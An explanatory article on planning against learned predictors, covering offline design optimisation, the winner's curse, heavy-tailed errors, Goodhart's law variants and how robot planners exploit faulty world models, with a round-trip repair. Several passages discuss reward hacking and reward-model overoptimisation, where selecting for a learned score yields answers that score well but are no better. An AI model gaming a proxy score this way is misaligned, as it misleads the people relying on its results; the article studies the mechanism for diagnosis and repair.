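# Planning against a learned predictor: how search exploits proxy models and how to check the result

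## What does it mean to plan against a learned predictor?

Planning against a learned predictor means choosing designs or actions by searching for those that a statistical model scores highly. An engineer first fits the model to records of past options and their outcomes. A search program then generates new options, scores each with the model, and returns the highest-scoring ones. Biologists use the method to design DNA and protein sequences, robotics researchers use it to choose a robot's next movements, and AI companies use it to steer chatbots towards answers that a model of human preferences rates well. The method is attractive because computing a score takes a fraction of a second, whereas making a protein and measuring it in a laboratory is slow and expensive. But the search responds only to the score, so it can return options that score well but aren't good.

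### The set-up

Much of the theory concerns the case in which nobody can try out new options during the search, which machine-learning researchers call offline model-based optimisation. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sets out its standard form. The past data consist of N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ describes an option and yᵢ is its measured value. The true value f(x) is what option x is worth when someone carries it out. Nobody has a formula for f, so the engineer trains a predictor f̂, usually a neural network, by adjusting its parameters to minimise the average squared difference between f̂(xᵢ) and yᵢ. The predicted value of x is f̂(x).

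A planner is any procedure that searches over options and picks those with the best predicted value. The options that it generates and scores are its proposals. A very simple planner generates n candidates and keeps the best. Another, gradient ascent, starts from some option and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇f̂(xₜ),

which moves the option a small distance (set by η) in the direction in which the predicted value rises fastest. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, study robot planners of a third type, the cross-entropy method. It samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again from a distribution fitted to those 30, and goes through 30 such rounds. More candidates or more rounds mean greater search strength.

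Whatever the planner, two different problems are in play:

| | Problem | What it takes to score one option |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner works on | choose x to maximise f̂(x) | one run of the predictor |
| What the user wants | choose x to maximise f(x) | carrying the option out and measuring the result |

The two have the same answer if f̂ equals f everywhere, which no trained model achieves. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, measure how far apart they are with the oracle gap, which is the average absolute difference between the true and predicted probability that a design meets its goal. The average is over the planner's proposals, not the past data. If the gap is at most ε, the planner's predicted success rate is within ε of the true rate. The gap depends on the proposals' true values, which are not available to the planner, and Fannjiang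 and Listgarten say it is not clear how to estimate it. They also point out that a small gap makes a score trustworthy but not necessarily high.

Tian and colleagues observe that a robot's plan can have a low predicted cost either because the plan is good or because the model underestimates its cost. The predicted cost alone does not distinguish the two cases. A planner exploits the predictor when it chooses an option because the predictor overrates it. Kim and colleagues call this "objective hacking", after "reward hacking", the usual term in research on agents that learn from rewards.

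### A house for sale

Suppose a homeowner wants to renovate and then sell. A model trained on several thousand past sales in the town predicts a house's price from its floor area, rooms, materials and fittings. A program generates ten thousand renovation packages, all costing about the same, and uses the model to predict the house's price after each one. The highest predicted price is 15% above the model's prediction for the house as it stands. That figure can mislead the owner in at least four ways.

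The predictor makes errors in both directions even on ordinary houses, and the top package out of ten thousand probably owes part of its rank to an error in its favour. (This is the winner's curse, the tendency of the option with the best estimate to be worth less than its estimate.)

The package may put five bathrooms into a two-bedroom house. No past sale resembles that house, so the predictor is extending a trend beyond the records that support it. An input like this is called an off-data input.

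The plan may include a steam oven. Steam ovens are associated with high prices because they tend to be in expensive kitchens, so adding one to a plain kitchen can raise the predicted price without raising the real price much.

Finally, the records contain sale prices, but the owner has to move by September and mostly wants a quick sale. The package could be the wrong choice even if the price rises exactly as predicted.

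The steam oven example has a real counterpart. Zillow's *She sheds, steam ovens can help sell homes for up to $17,400* (2023) analyzes 271 features and design terms in the listings of nearly 2 million homes sold in 2022. Steam ovens topped the list, with a sale price 5.3% above that of similar homes. But Zillow warned that installing one solely for resale might not pay, because buyers see it as a sign of a high-end kitchen with much else in it. The 2026 edition, *Cottagecore, customization & quartzite*, explains that Zillow estimates each home's price from its location, size, type and similar facts, then compares the estimate with the actual sale price. It reports premiums of 5.3% for quartzite countertops and 5.4% for docks, and states that such a premium is only an association. Zillow did not install ovens in randomly chosen kitchens, so its warning is a judgement about what the feature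 signals, not a measured effect. In the 2023 analysis, listings that mentioned a wine cellar sold for 1.2% more but took five days longer to sell.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical chatbot version of the oven example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long. A model of answer quality can then learn to give higher scores to longer answers, and selecting the answers with the highest scores yields longer answers that are no better.

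Three of the four failures have established names. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. It calls the lucky error regressional, the move into unfamiliar territory extremal, and the non-causal feature causal. In its simplest model of the regressional case, M = G + noise, where G is the goal and M is the measure. Selecting for a high M therefore selects for high noise as well as a high G, and this happens with any inexact measure.

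The causal case differs because it requires an intervention. A buyer who uses the same price model to find houses with expensive kitchens can rely on the steam oven as a clue, because the buyer is choosing among houses as they are. The clue fails for an owner who installs the oven to raise the predicted price. Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining category, adversarial, involves another party with its own goals, such as a seller who learns which words raise a pricing model's estimate and puts them in the listing. The mismatch between price and a quick sale can arise without such a party, and improving the model doesn't remove it, because even a perfect model would predict price rather than how quickly a house sells.

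### Why planners leave the data

One safeguard is to consider only houses like those that have already sold, but at its strictest this leaves only the options already in the data. Kuba, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Graphical Models*, imagine a predictor that is a table with one entry per option. If the entries for unseen options are random numbers, the planner returns whichever unseen option has the highest number by chance. If they are all minus infinity, the planner returns the best option in the past data, which the owner could have found by sorting a spreadsheet. The planner can improve on the past data only by relying on an assumption that links unseen options to seen ones.

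One such assumption is that an option's value is a sum of separate parts. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, a set of test problems for planners of this kind, illustrate it with the function

f(x, y) = −x² − y²,

whose maximum is 0, at the point (0, 0). Suppose the past data hold just three points: (0, 3) and (3, 0), each worth −9, and (3, 3), worth −18. The best x and the best y both appear in the records, but never together. If the value is a sum of an x-part and a y-part, the three records fix the value of the missing combination:

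f(0, 0) = f(0, 3) + f(3, 0) − f(3, 3) = −9 − 9 + 18 = 0.

No record comes near that value, but it can be inferred from them. Trabucco and colleagues trained a predictor on scattered points from this function, then ran plain gradient ascent on the predictor and found a design far better than any in the data.

The result depends on which points the data contain. *Designs from data* (Kumar and Geng, 2021) warns that no improvement would have been possible in the same example if the points had lain along a thin line parallel to the x-axis. In such data y never varies, so there is no information about what changing y would do.

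The town's sales records may include small houses with converted lofts and large houses with new kitchens, but no house with both. If a converted loft and a new kitchen add to the price independently, the model can correctly predict that the two together are worth more than either alone. But adding their values gives the wrong price if the only place for the loft stairs is the middle of the kitchen.

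Kuba and colleagues turn the idea into a general condition. They consider functions that split into a sum over small, possibly overlapping groups of variables. The data must then contain the best setting of each group somewhere, but need not contain all the best settings in a single example. This matters because the standard guarantee for a planner bounds its shortfall, up to a constant, by

max π(x)/p(x) × √(log(|F|/δ)/n).

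Here π(x) is the probability that a candidate search distribution gives to option x, p(x) is how often x occurs in the data, |F| is the number of functions the predictor could have been, and n is the number of records. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. If an option never occurs in the data, p(x) = 0, so the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. When the function splits into groups, the data only have to cover each group's settings, which is much easier.

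It is less certain how often real problems split so cleanly. Trabucco and colleagues suggest protein fluorescence as a possible example because, they argue, it breaks down into contributions from neighbouring amino acids. But Kim and colleagues stress that changing one amino acid can shift a protein's properties abruptly.

A model can also make errors on new combinations of familiar parts. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot arm has to move a cube. On 16% of the problems for which the planner found a working plan, it then replaced that plan with a failing one that had a better score. Only 3% of the planned actions fell outside the range of the training data, and forcing every action back into that range left the figure at 16%. The model was mispredicting sequences of ordinary actions. A plan can therefore be close to the training data in each of its actions but far from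 it as a whole, and this is the kind of option that scores best under the toy function.

Fannjiang and Listgarten describe the result as a trade-off in which the planner must stay near the data for its scores to be credible but move away from the data to find anything better. They note that the design problem would be easy if the best option were already among the familiar ones.

### Two opposite meanings of "oracle"

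The literature uses the word "oracle" in two opposite senses. Fannjiang and Listgarten use it for the trained model that the planner queries. *AutoNovo* (2026), on the automated discovery of DNA design programs, also uses it this way, for three neural networks that predict how accessible a stretch of DNA is inside a human cell line. *Oracle-Budgeted Protein Design with Stochastic Search and Iterative Imitation* (2026) instead uses "oracle" for the resource-intensive evaluation that determines how good a protein is, and calls the trained model that stands in for it the "proxy".

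Some papers use "oracle" both for a trained model and for a source of measured values. *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) uses it for a regression model that becomes unreliable far from its training data, but also allows the oracle to be a laboratory experiment. *Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) uses it for trained models that grade finished designs, and reserves "ground-truth oracle" for a complete table of measured values for all 65,536 DNA sequences of length eight. In *Design-Bench*, the "ground-truth oracle" for the superconductor problem is itself a trained model.

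Here, "predictor" always means the trained model whose score the planner tries to raise. A ground-truth check is a measurement of true value that does not depend on the predictor, such as an experiment, an exact simulator or a complete table of measured values. A second trained model that grades the planner's output is a learned judge, even if its makers use another name for it.

### Two meanings of "held-out"

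The term "held-out" causes similar trouble. In ordinary machine learning, it describes past examples that the engineer keeps out of training and uses to measure the predictor's test-set accuracy. Kumar and Geng explain that this works for prediction because the held-out examples and future cases are drawn from the same distribution. A planner's proposals come from a different distribution. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of a robot-planning study, uses "held-out" in the ordinary sense. It finds that the least accurate of three models was the best at long-range planning, although three models are too few to establish why.

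The other meaning concerns a check on the planner's output that the planner has no access to. *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026) describes a search for binding proteins guided by two models of molecular structure, Boltz-2 and AlphaFold2. The researchers kept a third, Chai-1, out of the generation of proposals, the selection among them and the final ranking. All three exclusions are necessary, since a scorer that influences the choice at any stage becomes part of what the planner is optimising. For the same reason Trabucco and colleagues forbid planners to query the ground truth even to tune their settings. (Chai-1 is still a trained model, so it serves here as a learned judge.)

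A scorer can also be hidden from one level of a search and used at another. In most of *AutoNovo*'s configurations, the program that designs DNA can query only one of the networks, but an outer search picks the best program with the help of a second network that the program cannot access. The second network is independent of each design but not of the choice of program, so *AutoNovo* also runs each finished program on a task that was not used to select it.

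The homeowner can use past sales kept out of training to check how well the model prices houses that have already sold. If none of those houses has the recommended package, the homeowner can't use them to find out what the package is worth. That requires sales of houses that do have the package, and the planner must not have used those sales to choose it.

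## Why does search find the predictor's mistakes?

An option's predicted value is its true value plus the predictor's error: f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x). If the errors are independent random draws from the same limited range, searching harder inflates the chosen option's predicted value but still finds better options on average. For true value to stall or fall, the errors must break this pattern, for example by including extreme outliers or by growing in the region the search moves into.

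### The winner's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option disappoints on average even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each option's estimate is right on average. Ito, Yabe and Fujimaki (2018), in *Unbiased Objective Estimation in Predictive Optimization*, give a short proof for objectives learned from data. Let x* be the best option and x̂ the option the planner picks. The planner picks x̂ because f̂(x̂) ≥ f̂(x*). On average over the training sets that the engineer might have collected, f̂(x*) equals f(x*), and no option has a true value above f(x*). Hence

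E[f̂(x̂)] ≥ f(x*) ≥ E[f(x̂)].

The option with the highest prediction has a predicted value that is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best option available. Its own true value is, on average, no higher than that. Ito and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin. Someone tosses it three times, estimates the chance of heads from the result, and bets on the face that came up more often, winning $1 if the call is correct. The estimated chance of heads is right on average, but the bettor expects to win 75 cents on average, when the true figure is 50 cents.

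If N options are equally good and the predictor's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, search picks the option with the most positive error. On average, that option's predicted value exceeds its true value by the expected maximum of the N errors, which is 0.85σ for 3 options, 1.54σ for 10, 2.51σ for 100 and 3.24σ for 1,000. The gap grows slowly because the expected maximum never exceeds σ√(2 ln N), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-n selection.

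The homeowner's program scored ten thousand renovation packages. Suppose that none of them raises the sale price and that the model's errors on them have a spread of 4%. The top package would still appear to add about 15% (3.85 × 4%), which is the entire gain the model predicted. This estimate is somewhat too high, because one model scores all the packages and makes similar errors on similar ones. An error common to every package doesn't change which one ranks first, so only the part of the error that varies between packages affects the choice.

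The curse weakens when some options are clearly better than others. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options, spacing the true values one σ apart lowers the average disappointment from 0.85σ to 0.54σ, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of 3σ, the disappointment is only 0.07σ. These figures are from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Because of a simulation error, the original article gave 0.22σ instead of 0.54σ, which made the curse appear to weaken considerably faster than it does.

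### How much of the gain is real

Now let the true values vary as well, following a normal distribution with spread τ around an average of zero. The predicted values then have variance τ² + σ², of which τ² comes from real differences. For an option with predicted value s, the expected true value is

E[f | f̂ = s] = s × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Only that fraction of an apparent advantage is real. The following figures are for τ = 1:

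| Candidates | σ = 1: apparent gain | σ = 1: real gain | σ = 2: apparent gain | σ = 2: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

When the predictor's noise increases from σ = 1 to σ = 2, the best of 100 has a much better predicted score but a worse true score.

The table also shows that the real gain rises in every column as the number of candidates grows, which most accounts of the curse leave out. At σ = 2, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 more than doubles the disappointment, from 2.75 to 5.80, but also more than doubles the real gain. Under these assumptions, a user who cares only about the outcome should search as hard as the budget allows and distrust the final predicted value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same formula and likewise concludes that true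 value would always rise with predicted value if the curse were the only problem. True value fell in its experiments, so there was also another problem.

Smith and Winkler recommend multiplying the estimate by the fraction before believing it, which they call "disciplined skepticism" and statisticians call shrinkage. Ito and colleagues mention a cruder version from finance, where analysts commonly halve a trading strategy's estimated return. In the model above, halving is exactly right when σ = τ but corrects far too little when σ = 2τ.

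If every option has the same σ, shrinkage lowers all the scores by the same factor and the same option wins. Shrinkage can change the choice when some predictions are noisier than others, as a commenter on the explainer *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* points out. With τ = 1, a score of 3 with σ = 2 shrinks to 0.6, and a score of 2 with σ = 0.5 shrinks to 1.6.

The difficulty is knowing σ and τ. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper on online experiments at Meta, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that such corrections are sensitive to the assumed distribution of true values, arguably more so after selection. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best procedure also depends on whether the target is bias in the winner's estimate or regret over the choice. A planner also needs σ to describe the spread of errors on its own proposals, and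 past data may reveal little about that.

### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring result depends on the errors being normally distributed. Suppose an option scores 10, and true values are normal with average 0 and standard deviation 1. If the errors follow the same distribution, a true value of 5 plus an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 plus an error of 10. A very high score is therefore good evidence of a high true value.

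If the errors instead have a heavy tail, extreme errors are much more common. For example, if their frequency falls off as 1/x⁴, an error of 10 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 5, but a true value of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a true value of 0. The option with the top score then almost certainly has an ordinary true value and a huge error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state when this happens. Let V be true value and X the error, and let the planner accept any option whose score X + V is at least t. As t rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options, provided that:

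- X and V are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which means that for large x the sum of two independent draws is about twice as likely to exceed x as one draw is (large totals come from a single huge draw);
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, in the sense that tᵖ Pr(V > t)/Pr(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1.

They also prove a converse for light tails. It assumes that X and V are independent, that V has a finite mean but no upper limit, and that Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) tends to 0, as it does for normal errors. The average true value of the accepted options then grows without limit.

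Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the equivalent for best-of-n selection when true value lies in a bounded range. With independent normal errors, the winner's expected true value keeps rising towards the top of the range as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off above the average. With heavier tails it returns to the average, so if the winner beats a random pick at some moderate n, its expected true value must peak and then decline.

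The decline can come very late. Gui and colleagues simulated searches of up to 512 candidates with errors drawn from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails the fewer its "degrees of freedom". By 512 candidates, true value had clearly started to fall with six or fewer degrees of freedom but was still rising with thirty, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually returns to the average. A larger search can therefore be unsafe even when true value is still rising.

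It is unclear whether real predictors have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models (predictors of which chatbot answers people prefer) gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This suggests to them that the errors are light-tailed too. They attribute the declines that other researchers have measured to error and true value not being independent.

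In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the problem, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this line of work to errors that depend on the goal.

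### Errors that grow where the search goes

Normal errors can also reverse the effect of search if their spread differs between good and bad options. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers. Correct answers get scores with mean μ_c and spread σ_c, and wrong answers get scores with mean μ_w and spread σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out, a small search improves accuracy and a large one destroys it. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

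n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

For means one unit apart and spreads of 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000. Raising the second spread to 1.5 lowers n* to about 7. Yano and colleagues present the formula as a rough scale, not the exact peak, but a modest change in spread clearly has a large effect.

Gui and colleagues show that if a predictor's errors are normally distributed and their spread is largest at one particular level of true value, the true value of the top-scoring option converges to that level as the search grows, even if that level is low. When the worst options have the largest errors, a large enough search does worse than picking at random. This happens even though the predictor's errors average zero at every level of true value.

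Trained predictors are likely to have errors that vary in this way. Training reduces the error at the recorded options but does little to control it beyond them, where the planner searches. Gradient ascent makes this visible. Since f̂ = f + e, the gradient splits in the same way:

∇f̂(x) = ∇f(x) + ∇e(x).

Each step climbs the true value and the error together. Take the earlier toy function f(x, y) = −x² − y², with records that all lie on the line y = 3. One predictor that matches every record exactly is

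f̂(x, y) = −x² − 9 + (y − 3).

Its slope in y is an accident of training, because y never varies in the records. It is +1, whereas the true slope there is −6. Starting from (2, 3) with η = 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.8 and adds 0.1 to y:

| Step | x | y | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.0 | −13.00 | −13.00 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 3.2 | −10.44 | −11.88 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 3.5 | −8.93 | −12.68 |
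| 10 | 0.21 | 4.0 | −8.05 | −16.05 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 5.0 | −7.00 | −25.00 |

At first the improvement in x, which the records cover, outweighs the damage in y. Once x is close to its best value, nearly all of the remaining predicted gain comes from changing y, and all of that gain is error. The predicted value rises throughout. This example has no noise and the predictor fits its data perfectly, so the winner's curse as derived above does not contribute. If the predictor had happened to learn a slope of −1 in y, the planner would have improved the design until y reached 0, then made it worse by continuing past 0.

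Real predictors can go wrong in many more directions. Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021) introduced *RoMA*, a method for design from past data. They point out that neural networks are far from smooth, so gradient ascent easily produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network's output is badly wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the changes are too small to see.

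A numerical example shows why gradients are so effective at finding the predictor's mistakes. Suppose an option has 10,000 numerical features, and the predictor's error has a slope of 0.02 in each, positive for some and negative for others. Changing every feature by 0.01 in a random direction typically shifts the error by about 0.02. A gradient step that changes each feature by the same amount in the direction that raises the error shifts it by 2, a hundred times as much. The best of a thousand random changes would get just over three times the typical shift, so random sampling would essentially never match that single step.

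An attacker and a gradient-based planner do much the same calculation, holding the network fixed and following the gradient of its output with respect to the input. The attacker keeps the change small so that the correct label stays the same, but the planner may move far from any real record. Planners that don't use gradients can also drift. For example, the cross-entropy method samples around the previous round's highest-scoring candidates, so the predictor's errors in one round affect where the next round searches.

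### Features that predict without causing

Features like the steam oven can mislead a planner even when the predictor is accurate for every case in its records. Research on algorithmic recourse, which is advice on how people can reverse a model's decision about them, has studied such features closely.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) uses the example of a hospital that admits visitors without a recent test only if a model rates their risk of Covid as low. Suppose that 10% of visitors are infected, and that 80% of infected visitors cough but only 10% of the others do. The model correctly gives a coughing visitor a 47% chance of infection and a visitor without a cough a 2% chance. A coughing visitor who takes cough drops changes the model's output from 47% to 2%, but is as likely to be infected as before. The model has learned how likely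 infection is among people who happen not to cough, but the planner needs to know how likely it is after someone suppresses a cough. More records of ordinary visitors would not help, because the model's predictions for them are already correct.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) expresses the distinction by giving each action a two separate effects:

x′ = x + G_xᵀa and y′ = y + G_yᵀa.

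The matrix G_x describes how actions change a person's features, and G_y describes how actions change the outcome. A planner that optimizes the score responds only to G_x. Cough drops, for example, have a nonzero entry for coughing in G_x but are zero in G_y, because they affect coughing without changing the outcome.

König and colleagues call a favourable decision "acceptance" and a real change in the outcome "improvement". They compared methods on four sets of simulated people, for whom the true effect of any action is known. In one set, a model predicts programming skill from causes, such as a university degree, and from signs of skill, such as the number of contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub. The methods that aimed for acceptance recommended only polishing the GitHub profile. In the three sets where such gaming was possible and worthwhile, these methods got people accepted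 but led to improvement for almost nobody.

This happens partly because adding contributions takes less effort than earning a degree, so a search for the easiest way to raise the score will tend to find the sign (contributions) before the cause (a degree). The people in the experiment are simulated, so it shows the mechanism but not how common it is in practice.

Their method allows only actions on causes of the outcome, and recommended a degree or work experience instead. They prove that an optimal predictor stays accurate after such actions if there are no unrecorded common causes and the person still resembles someone in the training data. The method needs at least a diagram of what causes what, which is rarely available. Off-data inputs also remain a problem, because changing a genuine cause can still produce a case unlike any in the training data.

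### Which kind of Goodhart's law?

The failures above correspond roughly to the four kinds of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish:

| What goes wrong | Closest kind | Effect of harder search on true value | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky error among many similar options | Regressional | Rises less than predicted if errors are normal; can return to the average if they are heavy-tailed | More records of the same sort, or more precise ones |
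| An off-data input | Extremal | Can rise and then fall | Records from the region the search enters |
| A non-causal feature | Causal | No change, or a loss if the action has side effects | Records of what happened when someone took the action |
| Another party games the predictor | Adversarial | Depends on that party's aims | Recent records, until the party adapts |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the first two rows to interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian shrinkage corrects for it, and the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

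Heavy-tailed errors do not fit neatly into this classification. An independent error with a heavy tail is regressional by definition, because the planner selects for noise and the relationship between predicted and true value does not change. But it can make true value rise and then fall, which is easy to mistake for the extremal kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the declines in its experiments mainly to the extremal kind, but acknowledges that unusual noise could also produce them.

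The word "adversarial" can also mislead. An adversarial example that gradient ascent finds in a predictor involves no adversary, so it belongs in the extremal row. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the adversarial kind for a system that actively manipulates the measure, and did not expect the models it tested to be capable of that. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad, and that it is defined by agents while the regressional and extremal categories are statistical. It also doubts that Goodhart's original law was about the regressional kind.

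The boundary between causal and extremal failures depends on what the records contain. The steam oven in a plain kitchen looked like a causal failure, but it is also an off-data input if no plain kitchen in the records has one. If the records include the quality of the rest of the kitchen, the model would learn from some sales of plain kitchens with steam ovens that the oven adds little. Without that information, the model will keep attributing the value of the whole kitchen to the oven, however many sales it learns from.

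## How much true value is lost as the search gets harder?

To measure the loss, a researcher has to carry out the planner's choice at every level of search strength. This is easy with a simulated robot, because the simulator can run any number of plans from the same starting position. Tian and colleagues did this for planners that use a world model, which predicts how a scene changes after a sequence of actions.

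### The cross-entropy method step by step

The world models in these tests turn a camera image into a list of numbers and predict how those numbers will change. The user supplies the goal as an image. A plan's predicted cost is the distance between the numbers the model predicts for the end of the plan and the numbers for the goal image. Each plan has 25 actions, which the model processes in five blocks of five.

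The cross-entropy method then searches as follows:

1. Choose a normal distribution, with a mean and a spread, for every number in the plan.
2. Draw 300 plans from it.
3. Compute the predicted cost of each plan with the world model.
4. Keep the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost.
5. Replace the old mean and spread with those of the 30 survivors.
6. Go back to step 2. After 30 rounds, return the mean as the finished plan.

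Step 5 lets the search move far from where it started. Suppose a plan consists of 50 numbers, and the predicted cost falls at the same constant rate as each of them rises. The best tenth of the samples then averages about 0.25 standard deviations higher in every number, and the spread shrinks by less than 1% per round. After 30 rounds the search has moved every number by about 6.6 of its original standard deviations. If the planner had instead drawn all 9,000 plans from the original distribution and kept the best, probably none of them would have had even one number that high.

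### The Wall task

In the Wall task, an agent must go through a door to reach another room. Tian and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method on 148 such problems with DINO-WM, a published world model, and executed the current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then dropped to 0.39 after the standard 30 rounds and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Tripling the number of candidates per round gave a success rate of 0.45 after 30 rounds, not significantly different from 0.39.

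The researchers also executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. In round 10, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20 only 44% did, so on average more than half of the predicted difference was the model's error.

Success declined much less in two other tasks, which used a world model called LeWM. It fell from 0.68 at the best round to 0.64 when a robot arm had to move a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 in another two-room task.

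### Thirteen combinations

Tian and colleagues turned this procedure into a general test of a planner. They run the planner once on each problem, execute its plan after every round, and count the problems that at least one of these plans solves. The adversarial rate is the share of those problems that the final plan fails to solve. They applied the test to three world models and two planners. The second planner, MPPI (model predictive path integral control), also samples in rounds, but averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with a lower predicted cost.

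| Task | Planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved in some round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | Cross-entropy | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
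| Wall | Cross-entropy | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | Cross-entropy | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | Cross-entropy | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | Cross-entropy | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

They conclude that the top seven combinations need repair and the other six do not. The gap between the two groups is small, with 15 losses out of 104 for the lowest of the seven and 15 out of 178 for the highest of the six, but ten of the 13 combinations fell into the same groups on a separate set of problems.

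The adversarial rate probably overstates the harm from extra search, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 30 plans worked, even by luck. With the cross-entropy method on Cube, the planner lost 25 problems, but its final success rate was only four points below its best single round. The drop from 0.56 to 0.39 on Wall is stronger evidence of harm, because it compares two fixed rounds over the same problems.

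The model's own output was a poor guide to which plans would fail when Tian and colleagues tested several scores on problems that the planner had already solved once. They report the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, so 0.5 is chance. For the predicted cost, this probability was 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. For distance from the training data, measured at the predicted end of the plan, it was 0.47 and 0.46. The best of the other scores based on the prediction reached 0.56 and 0.63. The predicted endings of nearly all the failing plans were as close to the training data as real images are, because the planner had searched for actions that lead to a realistic image of the goal.

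### Faulty position labels

The severe losses on Wall came from a mismatch in the published training data. The images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. DINO-WM learned both rates. Its validation loss looked normal, but it underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position. The failing plans exploited this error because their actions were too large.

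Tian and colleagues corrected the labels and trained the model a little further. Success after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. Extra training alone does not explain the improvement. On a set of 50 problems, success reached 0.42 after the same training with the original labels, compared with 0.84 with the corrected labels.

The most dramatic figures for DINO-WM come from a fixable data error, so they are a poor guide to the loss from an ordinary, well-trained predictor. They do show how much damage an error can do when the usual accuracy check misses it. The mislabelled positions don't explain LeWM's 47% on Reacher, a task in which the planner moves a jointed arm.

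### The round-trip repair

Tian and colleagues propose a repair that doesn't need corrected labels. A plan contains both actions and a predicted future, and the two should agree. To check this, a small second network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates which actions would lead from one to the other. If the estimate differs from the actions in the plan, the planner adds a penalty.

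Two states don't determine all five actions in a block, because many different sequences end in the same place. In the navigation tasks they do determine the sum of the actions, so the network estimates only the sum. For a plan a with H blocks, the mismatch is

r(a) = (1/H) Σₜ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²,

where ẑₜ and ẑₜ₊₁ are the predicted states before and after block t, g is the small network's estimate, and s(aₜ) is the sum of the actions in the block. The planner then minimises

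ĉ(a) + β × [σ(ĉ)/σ(r)] × r(a).

ĉ is the predicted cost, and σ is the spread over the candidates in the current round. The ratio puts the two terms on the same scale, so β alone sets the strength of the penalty. A Wall plan with oversized actions has a large mismatch because its predicted states imply smaller actions than the plan contains.

With this penalty, success after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube. MPPI with JEPA-WM improved from 0.56 to 0.94 on Wall. Simpler remedies did less for the cross-entropy method on Wall:

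| Method | Success on Wall |
|---|---|
| No repair, 30 rounds | 0.39 |
| Actions kept within the range of the training data | 0.52 |
| Search stopped at its best round | 0.56 |
| Penalty for disagreement among five predictors | 0.61 |
| Round-trip penalty | 0.76 |
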